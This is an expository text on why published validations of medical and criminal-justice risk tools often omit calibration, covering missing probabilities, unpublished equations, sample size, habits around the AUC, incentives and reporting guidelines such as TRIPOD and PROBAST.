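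Comparing the Collins and Alghoul reviews doesn't give a meaningful trend, because nearly all the surgical studies in the Alghoul review developed a model. The reviews also define calibration reporting differently, which can reverse the apparent trend. Collins and colleagues accepted a goodness-of-fit test such as Hosmer–Lemeshow as sufficient evidence of calibration, but Alghoul and colleagues did not. The published figures fall from 32% in 2010 to 20% in the surgical studies, but under the stricter rule the 2010 figure is about 14%, and the decline becomes an increase. The difference between 14% and 20% could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

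Comparisons within a single review avoid most of these problems, because the field and the definitions stay the same. Fahey and colleagues say that the reporting of both discrimination and calibration in stroke studies improved over time, but they give no figures by year. Their search ended in September 2015, too early to capture much effect from TRIPOD, a reporting guideline published that year.

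Saelmans and colleagues list each model in clinical use with the year of the article about its introduction. Researchers had checked calibration at development for five of the 17 models in articles up to 2020 (29%) and 13 of the 39 in later articles (33%), which is essentially no change. This comparison is rough because several models often come from the same article, and some models are older than the article that describes their use.

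The HIV studies do not show an improvement either. Eight of the nine published before 2021 reported calibration, compared with two of the four from 2021. One of the two later studies that did not report it had only eight events, so the lower proportion is not good evidence of a decline.

In 2014, Collins and colleagues saw no reason to believe that reporting had improved since 2010, because there had been no initiative to improve it. The later reviews cannot show whether it has improved since then. Repeating Collins and colleagues' count in the same 119 journals, with the same definition of calibration, could answer that question for external validations in medicine.

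## Tools and data that do not allow calibration to be measured

Some researchers may have left out calibration because they could not measure it. Many tools do not give probabilities, many developers do not publish their full equation, and many datasets contain few events or record a different outcome from the one the tool predicts. These obstacles are common, but researchers can still measure at least part of a tool's calibration in the face of most of them.

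### Scores and categories without probabilities

Developers often turn a regression model into a points score that staff can add up by hand. They round the coefficients to whole numbers, so that diabetes might count for two points and smoking for one. Collins and colleagues found that 62 of the 120 models in their review were simplified scores. Only nine of these came with a table (six) or a plot (three) linking the total score to a risk. The other 53, 44% of all the models, came without probabilities.

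Calibration can't be measured for a points score that doesn't come with a predicted risk. If 12% of people with seven points have a heart attack, nobody can say whether the score was too high or too low, although a researcher can still calculate the AUC from the order of the scores. Labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" have the same problem, and Collins and colleagues note that developers often don't say what risk the labels stand for. COMPAS scores from 1 to 10 are deciles, so a 10 means that the defendant scored in the top tenth of a reference group. That tenth could have a reoffending rate of 20% in one place and 60% in another.

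Anyone with the development data can remove this obstacle by calculating and publishing the event rate at each score, which is how the VRAG's norms were produced. Researchers can use the rates reported in a development paper as predictions even if the developers did not present them that way. The rates must not come from the validation sample, because the average prediction would then automatically match the event rate.

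If a tool has no published rates, the researcher can check whether the event rate rises with the score, and whether men and women with the same score have the same rate. The researcher can also publish the observed rate for each score so that the next validation study can test those rates.

Structured professional judgment produces a category by design. The assessor rates a list of risk factors, such as the 20 items of the HCR-20, a widely used guide to assessing violence risk. The assessor then weighs them without a formula and judges the risk to be low, moderate or high. Calibration cannot be measured from these categories alone, but assessors could add a percentage to each judgment. Weather forecasters have learned to give reliable probabilities this way, but they find out the next day whether it rained. A psychologist may wait years to learn whether someone reoffended.

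*The key role of base rates* (2025), a systematic review of four tools including the VRAG and the Static-99R, recommends that assessors rely less on probabilities and mainly on a person's percentile rank, because reoffending rates differ between countries and change over time, so the expected rates may be wrong. Using percentiles would have avoided the problem of the VRAG's inflated norms in Zurich. But a judge who hears that a man is in the 90th percentile still has to guess how likely he is to reoffend, and nobody can check the calibration of that guess. The review also recommends discussing what share of the people a tool flags will reoffend, which it estimates at only 3% to 13% for sexual offenses. Assessors need a local base rate to estimate that share, so they still have to consider absolute risk.

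Missing probabilities could explain many of the omissions in medicine, but not all. In the review by Collins and colleagues, 53 models (44%) had no probabilities, and 68% of the articles had no calibration result. If those models were spread evenly over the articles and none had its calibration measured, missing probabilities would account for about two thirds of the omissions.

### Unpublished and proprietary equations

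To calculate a person's risk from a logistic regression model, a researcher needs every coefficient and the intercept. *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* (Heus, Damen and colleagues, 2018) examined 146 articles from high-impact journals in 37 clinical fields. The articles should have included the full equation for 127 models, but did so for only 17% of them. Many articles left out the intercept or, for models that predict when an event will happen, the baseline survival. The articles appeared before the TRIPOD reporting guideline, so the share of models with a full equation may be higher now.

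Suppose a model adds 0.05 to the log-odds for each year of age and 0.7 for smoking. For a 60-year-old smoker, these add up to 3.7. With an intercept of −5 the predicted risk is 21%, and with an intercept of −6 it is 9%. A researcher who doesn't know the model's intercept can't calculate the E/O ratio or draw a calibration curve. The researcher can still calculate the AUC, because the intercept doesn't affect the order of the predictions. The researcher can also calculate the calibration slope, because adding the same amount to everyone's log-odds changes only the intercept of the calibration regression.

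Estimating the missing intercept from the validation data would make the average prediction correct by construction, so it is better to ask the developers for that one number. Sometimes it isn't clear whom to ask. In the Collins review, 45 articles only validated existing models, and seven of these did not cite a development article for any of the models they validated. One of the seven cited an "in press" paper that never appeared.

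However, many researchers who omitted calibration probably had access to the equation. Of the 78 articles, 53 did not report calibration, and only 27 had no known link to the developers. At least 26 of the articles that omitted calibration must therefore have had an author who helped develop a model they tested. Most of these authors could presumably have obtained the equation or, for a points score, the event rates in the development data. But some scores come from expert consensus and never had an equation.

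A secret equation is less of an obstacle to measuring calibration than a missing intercept. Only the predictions are needed from the model, so a hospital can test a commercial model if the software gives probabilities and the hospital stores them. Secrecy matters more when calibration is poor, because it is hard to find the cause or correct the weight of a single predictor without the equation.

FRAX, a tool for people at risk of osteoporosis, is a well-known example. It estimates the 10-year probability of a hip fracture and of any major osteoporotic fracture, which includes the spine, upper arm and wrist. The first version appeared in 2008, and *A new FRAX model for Brazil* reports versions for 81 countries or territories. Collins and colleagues wrote in 2014 that inadequate reporting made it impossible for independent researchers to evaluate FRAX.

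Researchers can test FRAX independently because its online calculator gives a probability to anyone who enters a patient's details. *Prognosis of fracture* (2010) tested it in an independent Australian cohort and found that it discriminated relatively poorly in men. Researchers have also built an approximate copy of part of the model by entering hundreds of thousands of combinations of patient details into the calculator.

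Entering patients by hand is still a serious obstacle in large studies. At one minute per person, 1,000 people take 17 hours and 100,000 take most of a working year, and copying errors are likely. Collins and colleagues describe the same difficulty with nomograms, which are diagrams for reading off a risk by hand. Six articles in their review only validated an existing nomogram. In three of these, the team included an author of the original paper. The other three tested nomograms whose developers had published a link to a web calculator instead of the equation.

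The FRAX algorithm was still not public in 2022, and the tool has continued to change. *Predictive value of BMD for hip and other fractures* (March 2026), a meta-analysis of bone density measurements, was intended to update it. The University of Gothenburg's *fracture risk assessment becomes more accurate* announced that new Swedish models would appear on the FRAX website on June 1, 2026. It also described proposed treatment thresholds that rise from a fracture probability of about 4.5% at age 40 to just over 21% at age 70 and above, so treatment would depend on the probabilities FRAX gives.

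Researchers who use an online calculator should record the version and the date, because an update during a study would mix predictions from two models. The FRAX developers could make calibration measurable by publishing the equation or letting researchers submit a whole dataset at once.

### Too few events

With few events, a researcher can still calculate calibration, but the result is imprecise. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, use a formula that takes account of how common the event is. For an E/O ratio of 1, it gives an approximate 95% range of

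exp(±1.96 × √((1 − r)/O))

where r is the event rate and O the number of events. The table shows this range for two studies with an event rate of 20%, along with the range for an AUC of 0.75, which comes from another formula in the same paper.

| Sample | Range around an E/O ratio of 1 | Range around an AUC of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people, 100 events | 0.84 to 1.19 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| 100 people, 20 events | 0.68 to 1.48 | 0.63 to 0.87 |

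In the smaller study, a perfectly calibrated model could easily seem to overestimate risk by 40%. The sample is also too small to distinguish a mediocre AUC from a very good one, yet researchers routinely report AUCs from samples of this size. A small sample is therefore a weak reason to report AUC but omit calibration.

The usual advice is to include at least 100 people with the event and 100 without it. This advice comes from simulations and from studies such as Collins, Ogundimu and Altman's *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (2015), which tested six published models on samples of various sizes from a large dataset and recommended at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more. A flexible calibration curve needs at least 200 people with the event and 200 without it. In the 2014 review by Collins and colleagues, the median was 106 events,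 so more than half of the datasets that reported a number had fewer than 200. The smallest had six events, which would give an E/O ratio of 1 a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 2.2.

Even 200 events can be too few to measure calibration precisely. In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) simulated validation studies of a model for deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg). The model was perfectly calibrated in the simulated population. With 200 events among 922 people, the confidence interval for the AUC was 0.06 wide on average, but the one for the calibration slope was 0.33 wide, running from roughly 0.84 to 1.17. Narrowing the slope's interval to 0.2 took 531 events, while an interval of 0.1 for the AUC took 85.

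The slope needs so many people because it depends on the contrast between high and low predictions. If the predictions are correct, its standard error is approximately

1 / √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(Lᵢ − L̄)²)

where Lᵢ is the logit of a person's predicted probability and L̄ is the average logit, weighted by p(1 − p). When everyone's predicted risk is similar, the differences Lᵢ − L̄ are small and the standard error is large. In the simulations with the narrowest spread of predictions, the slope's interval was more than 1 wide even with about 500 events.

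Researchers can now calculate a sample size for their own model and population. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, describe the procedure:

1. Estimate the event rate, the AUC and the distribution of predictions in the new population. The development study is usually the best starting point.
2. Assume that the model is well calibrated. This is the cautious choice, because a slope below 1 requires fewer people.
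3. Decide how wide the confidence interval may be for each performance measure.
4. Calculate the sample size for each measure and use the largest.

A program called pmvalsampsize, available for R and Stata, does the calculation with one line of code. For a model that predicts whether patients in the hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate, it gave 347 people for the AUC and 949 for the calibration slope. The researchers then simulated calibration curves from samples of different sizes, again assuming perfect calibration:

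| People | Events | Typical spread of the curves |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 percentage points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 points |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 points |

The sample size of 949 is for a slope interval 0.3 wide, and narrowing the interval to 0.2 raises the requirement to 2,137. The allowed width for the AUC was 0.1, but the two measures have different scales, so it is hard to say whether the targets were equally strict. Calibration seems to need more data than discrimination, but how much more depends on the precision the researcher wants.

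A calibration curve from a very small sample can be misleading. In simulations with 100 patients and about 43 events, some curves showed an event rate near 30% among patients whose predicted risk was below 5%, although the model was perfectly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues therefore consider it defensible to report only the calibration intercept and slope for small datasets.

Imprecise results are still useful because other researchers can combine them, provided the small studies report their E/O ratios. Ten studies with 20 events among 100 people each would together have 200 events. If the combined ratio were 1, the range around it would narrow to between 0.88 and 1.13, assuming the true ratio is the same everywhere. When the sample size is fixed, as with existing hospital records, the researcher can run the calculation in reverse to see how precise the results would be before paying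 for the data.

### Outcomes and predictors that do not match the model

A predicted probability refers to a particular event within a particular period. Of the 45 articles in the Collins review that only validated existing models, 17 (38%) deliberately used a different outcome from the original model's, and it was unclear in another six whether the outcome was the same. For example, a researcher might count self-reported diabetes instead of diabetes diagnosed by a glucose test, or use a model developed for one time point to predict events at another.

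An accurate tool can look badly calibrated if the follow-up period differs from the period its predictions cover. Suppose a tool correctly predicts that 35% of a group will reoffend within seven years, but the researcher has only three years of data. If people reoffend at a steady rate, 17% will have reoffended by then, and the E/O ratio will be about 2. The researcher could convert the seven-year prediction into a three-year one by assuming a steady rate, but that is a strong assumption because people who reoffend often do so early.

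Developers of models that predict when an event will happen can solve this problem by publishing the baseline survival for several periods. In the most common type of model, the predicted risk by time t is

1 − S₀(t)^h

where S₀(t) is the share of people with baseline characteristics who are still free of the event at time t, and h is how many times higher the person's event rate is than theirs. If the ten-year baseline survival is 90% and h is 2, the ten-year risk is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. A researcher with five years of data needs the five-year baseline survival, which the development paper may not give.

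Deaths can cause a mismatch even when the period is right. FRAX accounts for the chance that a person will die before having a fracture. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 100 have a fracture within ten years and 300 die without one. The correct average prediction is 10%. A standard survival analysis treats the people who died as if they had left the study, and estimates a fracture risk of about 12% if fractures and deaths occur at steady rates. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that FRAX underestimates risk. Researchers can avoid this error by counting people who died without a fracture as not having had one.

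Data that don't match a tool's follow-up period or outcome can sometimes still show whether it overestimates or underestimates risk. If a tool predicts that 50 people will reoffend within seven years and 70 have already done so after three, it underestimates risk. If it predicts that 40 people will commit a sexual offense and the records show only 25 people with any violent offense, including sexual offenses, it overestimates risk. A small difference could be due to chance.

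Researchers sometimes change the outcome for a good reason, such as finding out whether a heart disease score also identifies people at risk of stroke. The AUC is a natural measure for that purpose, because the score was not designed to give the probability of a stroke. Researchers can still report the stroke rate at each score, so that others can test those rates as predictions. This reason for omitting calibration rarely applies to articles that both develop and validate a model, because the same team chooses the outcome for both steps.

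The data may also lack a predictor that the model needs. One study in the Collins review had no data on a predictor, so the researchers set it to zero for everyone. If higher values mean higher risk, this makes the predictions too low for people whose true value is above zero. The AUC may still be fairly high, because the other predictors can still rank people, but the E/O ratio now describes the model without that predictor instead of the original model. This is useful only to clinics that don't record the predictor either.

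## Habits and incentives that leave calibration out

Many researchers who omitted calibration probably had the predicted probabilities and the sample size needed to measure it, but published only an AUC. Collins and colleagues called the omission inexplicable, and there is still little direct evidence about the reasons. No survey or interview study seems to have asked researchers why they left calibration out of validation studies. The proposed explanations therefore vary in how well they are supported. Researchers have given a few of these reasons in print, others are inferred from patterns in published studies, and some are plausible but untested.

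*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a review of 91 studies, found that only a minority evaluated calibration. In a few papers, the researchers said they had assessed it but gave no results. The reasons for these omissions are not documented. The results may have been bad, or the researchers may have thought them unimportant.

Some omissions are probably careless. In the review by Collins and colleagues, 42 of the 78 articles did not mention missing data, nine did not give the dates of data collection, and 17 of the 57 that reported an AUC gave no confidence interval for it. Few researchers have anything to gain by hiding a date. *Artificial Intelligence Applications for COVID-19 in Intensive Care and Emergency Settings* found a similar pattern. The median study reported 48% of the relevant items on a checklist, and calibration was one of eight items that no more than a quarter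 of the studies reported. Carelessness is only an inference from these omissions, and it does not fully explain why calibration is missing. If it did, articles would omit the AUC about as often as calibration, but more than twice as many of the 78 articles reported an AUC as reported calibration.

### How the AUC became the standard

The preference for the AUC in violence research can be traced to a criticism of earlier accuracy measures. Until the early 1990s, most studies treated a risk assessment as a yes-or-no prediction and counted how often it was right. One common measure was the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who go on to be violent. In *Assessing Predictions of Violence*, Mossman (1994) objected that such measures did not control for the base rate. Mossman reanalyzed 58 datasets from 44 studies with ROC curves and concluded that mental health professionals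 predicted violence substantially better than chance.

Another article from the same year, Mossman's *Further Comments on Portraying the Accuracy of Violence Predictions*, illustrates the problem with two imaginary tests. Test 1 flags 90% of violent people and 50% of non-violent people. Test 2 flags 50% and 10%. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 are violent. If staff give everyone Test 1, it flags 90 violent people and 450 others, for a positive predictive value of 17%. If they give everyone Test 2 first and use Test 1 only on the 140 people it flags, Test 1 flags 45 violent people and 45 others, for a positive predictive value of 50%.

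Test 1 is equally good at telling violent from non-violent people in both cases. Only the base rate has changed, from 10% to 36%. The general formula is

PPV = s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

where s is the share of violent people whom the test flags, f the share of non-violent people whom it flags, and r the base rate. The AUC has no r in it. It compares one violent person with one non-violent person, so it doesn't matter how many there are of each, provided the scores within the two groups stay the same.

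Rice and Harris, who had both helped develop the VRAG, made the same case with real data in *Violent Recidivism* (1995). They followed 799 previously violent men and varied the base rate by using follow-ups of 3.5, 6 and 10 years, changing the definition of violent reoffending, and looking at a high-risk subgroup. They concluded that ROC methods had an advantage over other measures because they did not depend on the base rate or the choice of cutoff. They also described the method's limitations and urged some caution.

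Because the AUC does not depend on the base rate, it is useful for comparing predictions made in different settings. Mossman compared a statistical formula with nurses' predictions. The formula was for mentally disordered offenders, 31% of whom reoffended violently over several years. The nurses predicted which new patients would attack someone on the ward within a week, and 17% of the patients did. The AUCs were 0.77 for the formula and 0.71 for the nurses, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Positive predictive values depend on the base rate as well as the quality of the predictions, so comparing them would have mixed up the two.

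The nurses' data also allow a rough check of calibration, because the nurses had estimated each patient's probability of an attack in steps of ten percentage points. The researchers who collected the data then grouped the estimates:

| Nurses' estimate | Patients | Patients who attacked someone | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30% | 84 | 8 | 10% | 5–18% |
| 40–60% | 50 | 12 | 24% | 14–37% |
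| 70–100% | 15 | 6 | 40% | 20–64% |

In the two upper groups, even the lowest possible estimate is above the confidence interval. If the average estimate in each group was near the middle of its range, the nurses expected about 50 attackers and there were 26, an E/O ratio of 1.9. Part of this gap may exist because staff prevented attacks by the patients who worried them most. The gap cannot be detected from the AUC of 0.71.

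Nearly two decades later, Singh (2013) answered the base-rate argument in *Predictive Validity Performance Indicators in Violence Risk Assessment*, arguing that the two kinds of measure serve different purposes. The AUC describes how well a tool could have separated people who became violent from those who did not, once the outcomes are known. A clinician wants to know whether a prediction made today will come true, and that depends on the base rate. Singh imagines two towns. In Dangerville, 99% of the people judged to be high-risk become violent, and in Peaceton 1% do. A measure that did not reflect this difference would be of little help in deciding whom to detain.

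In another of Singh's examples, 100 men are scored on the Static-99, the checklist for sexual reoffending. One man scores 5 and reoffends, and the other 99 score from 0 to 4 and do not. The AUC is a perfect 1.00, although the tool's high-risk category starts at 6 and none of the men are in it.

Mossman and Singh are both right about the measures they discuss. As Mossman said, the positive predictive value describes a tool's own ability poorly because it changes with the population. Calibration also changes with the population, but an E/O ratio is meant to describe how well a tool's probabilities fit a particular population. The base-rate argument is therefore a good reason to report the AUC, but it doesn't justify leaving out the E/O ratio, since a study can report both in two sentences.

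Habit is another documented reason that the AUC dominates. According to Singh, apart from the AUC's independence from the base rate and the cutoff, the reason violence researchers most often give for using it is that it has become the standard in their field. More than half of their validation studies report only the AUC. *Risk assessment and receiver operating characteristic curves* likewise describes Mossman's work as influential and observes that most studies now treat a statistically significant AUC as the evidence that a tool is valid. That standard is low enough that the VRAG met it in Zurich, although its norms predicted twice as many reoffenders as there were.

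These statements document only why researchers include the AUC. We can reasonably infer that they omit calibration for the same reason, because a researcher who copies the methods of earlier studies will also leave out what those studies left out.

Convenience may reinforce the habit, though how much is conjecture. Calculating the AUC takes only a score and an outcome for each person, and the usual statistics packages do it. To calculate an E/O ratio, the researcher also has to find the right table of norms and match it to the follow-up period. The AUC also has verbal labels, such as "moderate" or "large", which make it easy to describe in an abstract. Singh warns that these labels vary between authors and that nobody designed them for judging predictive models.

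### No agreed measure

Researchers in criminal justice still had no standard way to report calibration when Hanson proposed the E/O ratio in 2017. In the same journal issue, Helmus and Babchishin (2017) listed five suitable methods for analyzing discrimination in their *Primer on Risk Assessment and the Statistics Used to Evaluate Its Accuracy*, but wrote that there was no consensus on calibration statistics. The effect of this lack of consensus on what researchers reported is inferred rather than documented.

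The studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed suggest that the lack of a convention was not the main obstacle to reporting calibration. Nine of the 36 studies appeared from 2018 onward, after Hanson's 2017 article, and the reviewers recorded no E/O ratio or Brier score in any of them. Five of the nine tested the Static-99 or its revision, which have published norms. Three or four years is a short time for a new convention to spread, and some of these researchers had probably finished their analyses before Hanson's article appeared. Still, the two studies that reported calibration date from 2014 and 2017, so the lack of a convention had not prevented those researchers from calculating a ratio.

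The explanation is weaker in medicine. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test had existed for about 30 years when the 78 articles in the Collins review appeared. It is a poor test, but it was well known and researchers could have reported it. Two thirds of the articles contained neither this test nor a calibration plot.

Some guidance may have added to the problem by using the word "calibration" for something else. Singh's primer defines the term correctly, but then classifies the positive predictive value and the "number needed to detain" (1 divided by the positive predictive value) as calibration measures for high-risk groups. Neither measure includes a predicted probability, so neither can show whether the predicted probabilities were accurate.

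Positive predictive value doesn't measure calibration, as the VRAG data from Zurich show. With a cutoff of 30%, the norms flag 133 men, of whom 32 reoffended, so the positive predictive value is 24%. The men's average norm was 49%, so the tool overestimated this group's risk. If their average norm had been 24%, the tool would have been right on average about the group, and the positive predictive value would have been the same. A high value isn't a sign of good calibration either. If a tool predicts a 90% risk for a group and 60% of them reoffend, the positive predictive value is 60% and the prediction is 30 points too high.

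A researcher who follows this classification could report a positive predictive value and believe they had assessed calibration. It is unclear whether many have done so. Singh wrote that the field was overdue for calibration measures that do not depend on a single cutoff, but the calibration curve was already such a measure. The one global index that Singh listed as available, the net reclassification index, compares how two models sort people into risk categories and does not measure calibration in the usual sense.

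### Unwelcome results and who does the testing

A poor calibration result is awkward for anyone with a stake in a tool. An AUC of 0.72 can pass as good, but it is hard to present a tool as a success if it predicted twice as many reoffenders as there were. Many people who run validation studies have such a stake. In 51 of the 78 medical articles, at least one author had helped to develop a model being tested, either in the same article or earlier. In criminal justice, Fazel and colleagues report that most funding has come from government agencies, many of which commission a tool's developers to evaluate it. An agency that already uses the tool may not welcome a poor result either.

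Developers' stake in their models is documented, and there is some evidence that it affects published results. In the medical articles, the average AUC was 0.78 when a model's developers tested it and 0.72 when independent researchers did. Collins and colleagues suspect that developers interpret their results too favorably and may publish only the validations that went well. Fazel and colleagues also found that AUCs were typically higher in studies with a developer among the authors, and in studies with fewer than 500 participants. The highest AUC for the Static-99 came from a small study in which the tool's developers took part.

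Part of this difference has innocent explanations. Developers know how to score their own tool, and they often test it on people who resemble the development sample. In 12 of the 33 articles that both developed and validated a model, the validation patients came from the same center at a later date. The middle half of the medical AUCs ran from 0.69 to 0.88 for developers and from 0.66 to 0.77 for independent teams, so the two ranges overlap widely. Fazel and colleagues also tested statistically for publication bias across all the tools and found no clear sign of it, although such a test can easily miss a moderate bias in a few dozen varied studies.

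The distribution of published AUCs is another sign of selective reporting. Many researchers regard 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 as the thresholds for an acceptable, good or excellent model. If everyone reported the first analysis they had planned, the distribution would be smooth around these values. But in the abstracts of medical papers, there are too many AUCs just above the thresholds and too few just below, as one would expect if some researchers tried several models or subgroups and reported the highest AUC.

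All this evidence concerns discrimination. It shows that researchers are willing to select results, which makes it more plausible that some omit bad calibration plots, but it does not show that they do. A comparable analysis of published Hosmer–Lemeshow p-values would test this more directly, because a surplus just above 0.05 would suggest that researchers adjust or suppress unfavorable calibration results.

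If a stake in a tool made researchers hide miscalibration, developers should omit calibration more often than independent teams. The published counts for the medical articles don't show whether they do. Of the 78 articles, 51 had a link to the developers and 27 had no known link, and 53 omitted calibration. Those 53 could include all 51 linked articles and two of the others, or all 27 articles without a known link and only 26 of the linked ones.

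In criminal justice, the two studies that reported calibration are evidence against the hypothesis. Both had a co-author who had helped to develop the revised Static-99, and both published an E/O ratio above 1, one as high as 1.90. Hanson, who proposed the ratio, is also one of the tool's developers. Two studies of one tool are weak evidence, though, and these researchers may be unusually scrupulous. The developers of OASys, which prisons and probation services in England and Wales use, fit the hypothesis better. Their two studies covered 92,514 and 196,493 people, far more than are needed to assess calibration, and Fazel and colleagues recorded no calibration result from either. But most independent studies of other tools reported none either, so the developers' stake may not explain the omission.

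Incentives can also favor reporting calibration. A team that wants to replace an old model with a new one has good reason to show that the old one is miscalibrated. Researchers who suspected that heart disease models underestimate risk in people with HIV mostly reported calibration, because they were looking for a discrepancy. The idea that studies generally omit calibration because the results are unwelcome is therefore conjecture. The closest thing to direct support is the few suicide studies that mention assessing calibration but don't give the result.

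### The belief that calibration can wait

Many researchers regard calibration as specific to each setting. Helmus (2021), for example, writes in *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted* that the rankings from structured risk tools hold up across samples and settings, but the reoffending rates linked to the scores do not. Helmus considers the ranking sufficient for almost all decisions, such as how closely to supervise someone.

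Reoffending rates varied across the Static-99R studies. In Texas, 4% of the men were rearrested for a sexual offense within five years, compared with a reoffending rate of about 7% in routine samples. The year of release, the type of offense and the definition of reoffending explain little of the variation between samples, so an E/O ratio from Canada may be of limited use in Austria. Calibration is also easier to repair than a poor ranking. On this view, a researcher should first establish whether a tool ranks people well, because a tool that ranks them poorly isn't worth calibrating.

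That order of work makes sense for someone developing a tool, but it is a weak reason to omit calibration from a validation study, which already contains both the predictions and the outcomes. If reoffending rates differ from place to place, a study in Texas may be the only source of information about how well the norms fit Texas. Researchers know that the rates vary only because some of them published comparisons of expected and observed rates.

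The difference between stable rankings and unstable rates is also smaller than it sounds. In the six large independent studies of the LSI-R, a widely used tool for predicting general reoffending, the AUC ranged from 0.58, only slightly better than chance, to 0.69. Researchers do not treat this variation as a reason to stop reporting AUCs.

Researchers who leave calibration for later may never get to it. Of the 56 prediction models that Saelmans and colleagues found in clinical use, only six had a calibration result from an external validation. Correcting a model's calibration also requires measuring it first, because the correction is calculated from the gap between predicted and observed risk.

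Helmus names an important exception to the rule that ranking is enough. As of 2015, 20 American states and the District of Columbia had civil commitment laws, which let a court detain people after their sentence because they are likely to commit another sexual offense. In Washington state, "likely" means a probability above 50%. Helmus finds it ironic that one of the most severe restrictions of liberty depends on the least reliable information the tools provide.

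The five-year norms of the Static-99R for routine samples run from 1% to 53%, so only the highest scores reach the Washington threshold. If the overestimation in Texas was the same at every score, the top norm of 53% would correspond to a real rate of about 28%. A man with the top score could still meet the legal threshold, because the norms cover only five years and many offenses are never detected. But a court can't weigh these considerations without knowing how well the norms fit the local population.

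Medicine has many more such exceptions, because doctors often tell patients their risk. Kerr (2017) puts calibration first for this reason in *Evaluating Risk Models*, slides for a biostatistics course at the University of Washington. Kerr says a risk model must be calibrated to be valid and must perform well to be useful, and calls calibration crucial whenever a model will convey information to a patient.

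The belief that calibration is local is well documented, but the idea that it leads researchers to omit calibration is conjecture. One counterexample is Helmus, who holds the belief but co-wrote the Texas study that found the ratio of 1.90.

### Accuracy and ranking in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have their own reasons to put calibration second. In many of their tasks, the user needs an answer, not a probability. If a program sorts photographs or reads handwritten postcodes, the share it gets right directly measures its usefulness. A single number also lets hundreds of teams compare their methods on the same test, which has helped the field progress quickly. If somebody later needs the probabilities, temperature scaling can adjust them without changing the answers.

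These reasons don't apply to a tool that estimates a patient's risk. If 5% of patients have the event, a program that always answers "no event" is right 95% of the time but identifies none of the patients who will have it. A doctor who wants to weigh the harm of treatment against its benefit needs the probability. Yet the habit seems to persist when researchers work with medical data. In the review of AI models for kidney disease, more than ten times as many studies reported accuracy as assessed calibration. Some researchers also tune their models to maximize the AUC, as Yusufujiang and colleagues did with their blood clot models, so the software discards alternatives that might have been better calibrated.

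There is less evidence that machine learning has made reporting worse. Most of the articles in the Collins review omitted calibration, even though 92 of the 120 models came from logistic or Cox regression, the traditional methods of medical statistics. The recent studies of AI models for surgical complications were, if anything, slightly more likely than those articles to report calibration, if a goodness-of-fit test alone does not count. However, the two reviews cover different kinds of study.

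A fair test would compare the two traditions within one field. *Prediction models for progression and outcomes in degenerative cervical myelopathy* reviews both logistic regression and machine-learning models for a disease in which the spine compresses the spinal cord. Calibration was among the items that the studies most often failed to report properly. But the review covers only 12 studies and gives no separate count for each method, so it can't show whether machine-learning researchers omitted calibration more often. It is documented that they judge models by accuracy or ranking, but it is conjecture that this makes them less likely than other medical researchers to report calibration.

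## How to report calibration and how to judge a study that omits it

In January 2015, more than ten journals published TRIPOD, a 22-item checklist for reporting medical prediction models. Two items cover performance. As Heus and colleagues reproduce them, authors should "specify all measures used to assess model performance" and report the results with confidence intervals. Neither item contains the word "calibration", but the longer document that accompanied the checklist recommended a calibration plot with an intercept and slope instead of a significance test.

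*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced this checklist with one of 27 items for both regression and machine-learning models. Under item 12e, researchers should specify "all measures and plots used (and their rationale)", with "discrimination, calibration, clinical utility" as examples. Under item 23a, they should report performance estimates "with confidence intervals, including for any key subgroups". Researchers validating a model should also explain how they calculated the predictions, compare their participants with those in the development data, and give the results of any recalibration. The abstract should name the performance measures and give the estimates.

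Item 12e of TRIPOD+AI lists calibration only as an example, so researchers who measured only the AUC could report that and claim to have followed the item's wording. Collins and colleagues state that the guideline does not prescribe how to evaluate a model and is not a tool for judging quality.

Systematic reviewers use a different instrument, PROBAST, to judge a study's risk of bias, the potential for systematic error in its performance estimates. Question 4.7 of the 2019 version, quoted in *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, was "Were relevant model performance measures evaluated appropriately?" *PROBAST+AI*, the 2025 update by Moons, Damen and colleagues, lists "calibration, discrimination, and net benefit" as examples of these measures. Under PROBAST's rules, a study with a high risk of bias in any one domain, such as the analysis, is rated high risk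 overall. A study that omits calibration can therefore get a poor rating even if its AUC is correct. The rating reflects a flaw in the evaluation and does not show that the model's probabilities are wrong.

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, the STRATOS guidance published in *Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025, lists four essentials: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and the distribution of predictions by outcome. In the preprint, Van Calster and colleagues ask for confidence intervals where possible, except for clinical utility, where statisticians still disagree about their use. For internal validation, they consider a ratio of observed to expected events and a calibration slope sufficient. They also recommend publishing the study protocol in advance so that researchers can't choose the most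 flattering measures afterwards.

### Whether guidelines changed practice

Only studies that compare two periods can show whether reporting has changed. *TRIPOD statement* (Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues, 2020) compared 32 articles from 2012 to 2014 with 38 from 2016 and 2017, all from seven leading general medical journals. The share that reported calibration rose from 66% to 87%, and the share with a calibration plot rose from 50% to 82%. Because the samples are small, the true increase could be anywhere from about 2 to 41 percentage points for reporting calibration and from about 10 to 53 points for including a plot.

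TRIPOD probably did not cause the improvement. Articles reported 74% of the checklist's items before it was published and 76% afterwards. Reporting was no more complete in articles that cited TRIPOD, or in journals that required authors to follow it, than in the others. The mix of studies also changed, with pure external validations, in which calibration matters most, rising from 13% of the earlier articles to 26% of the later ones.

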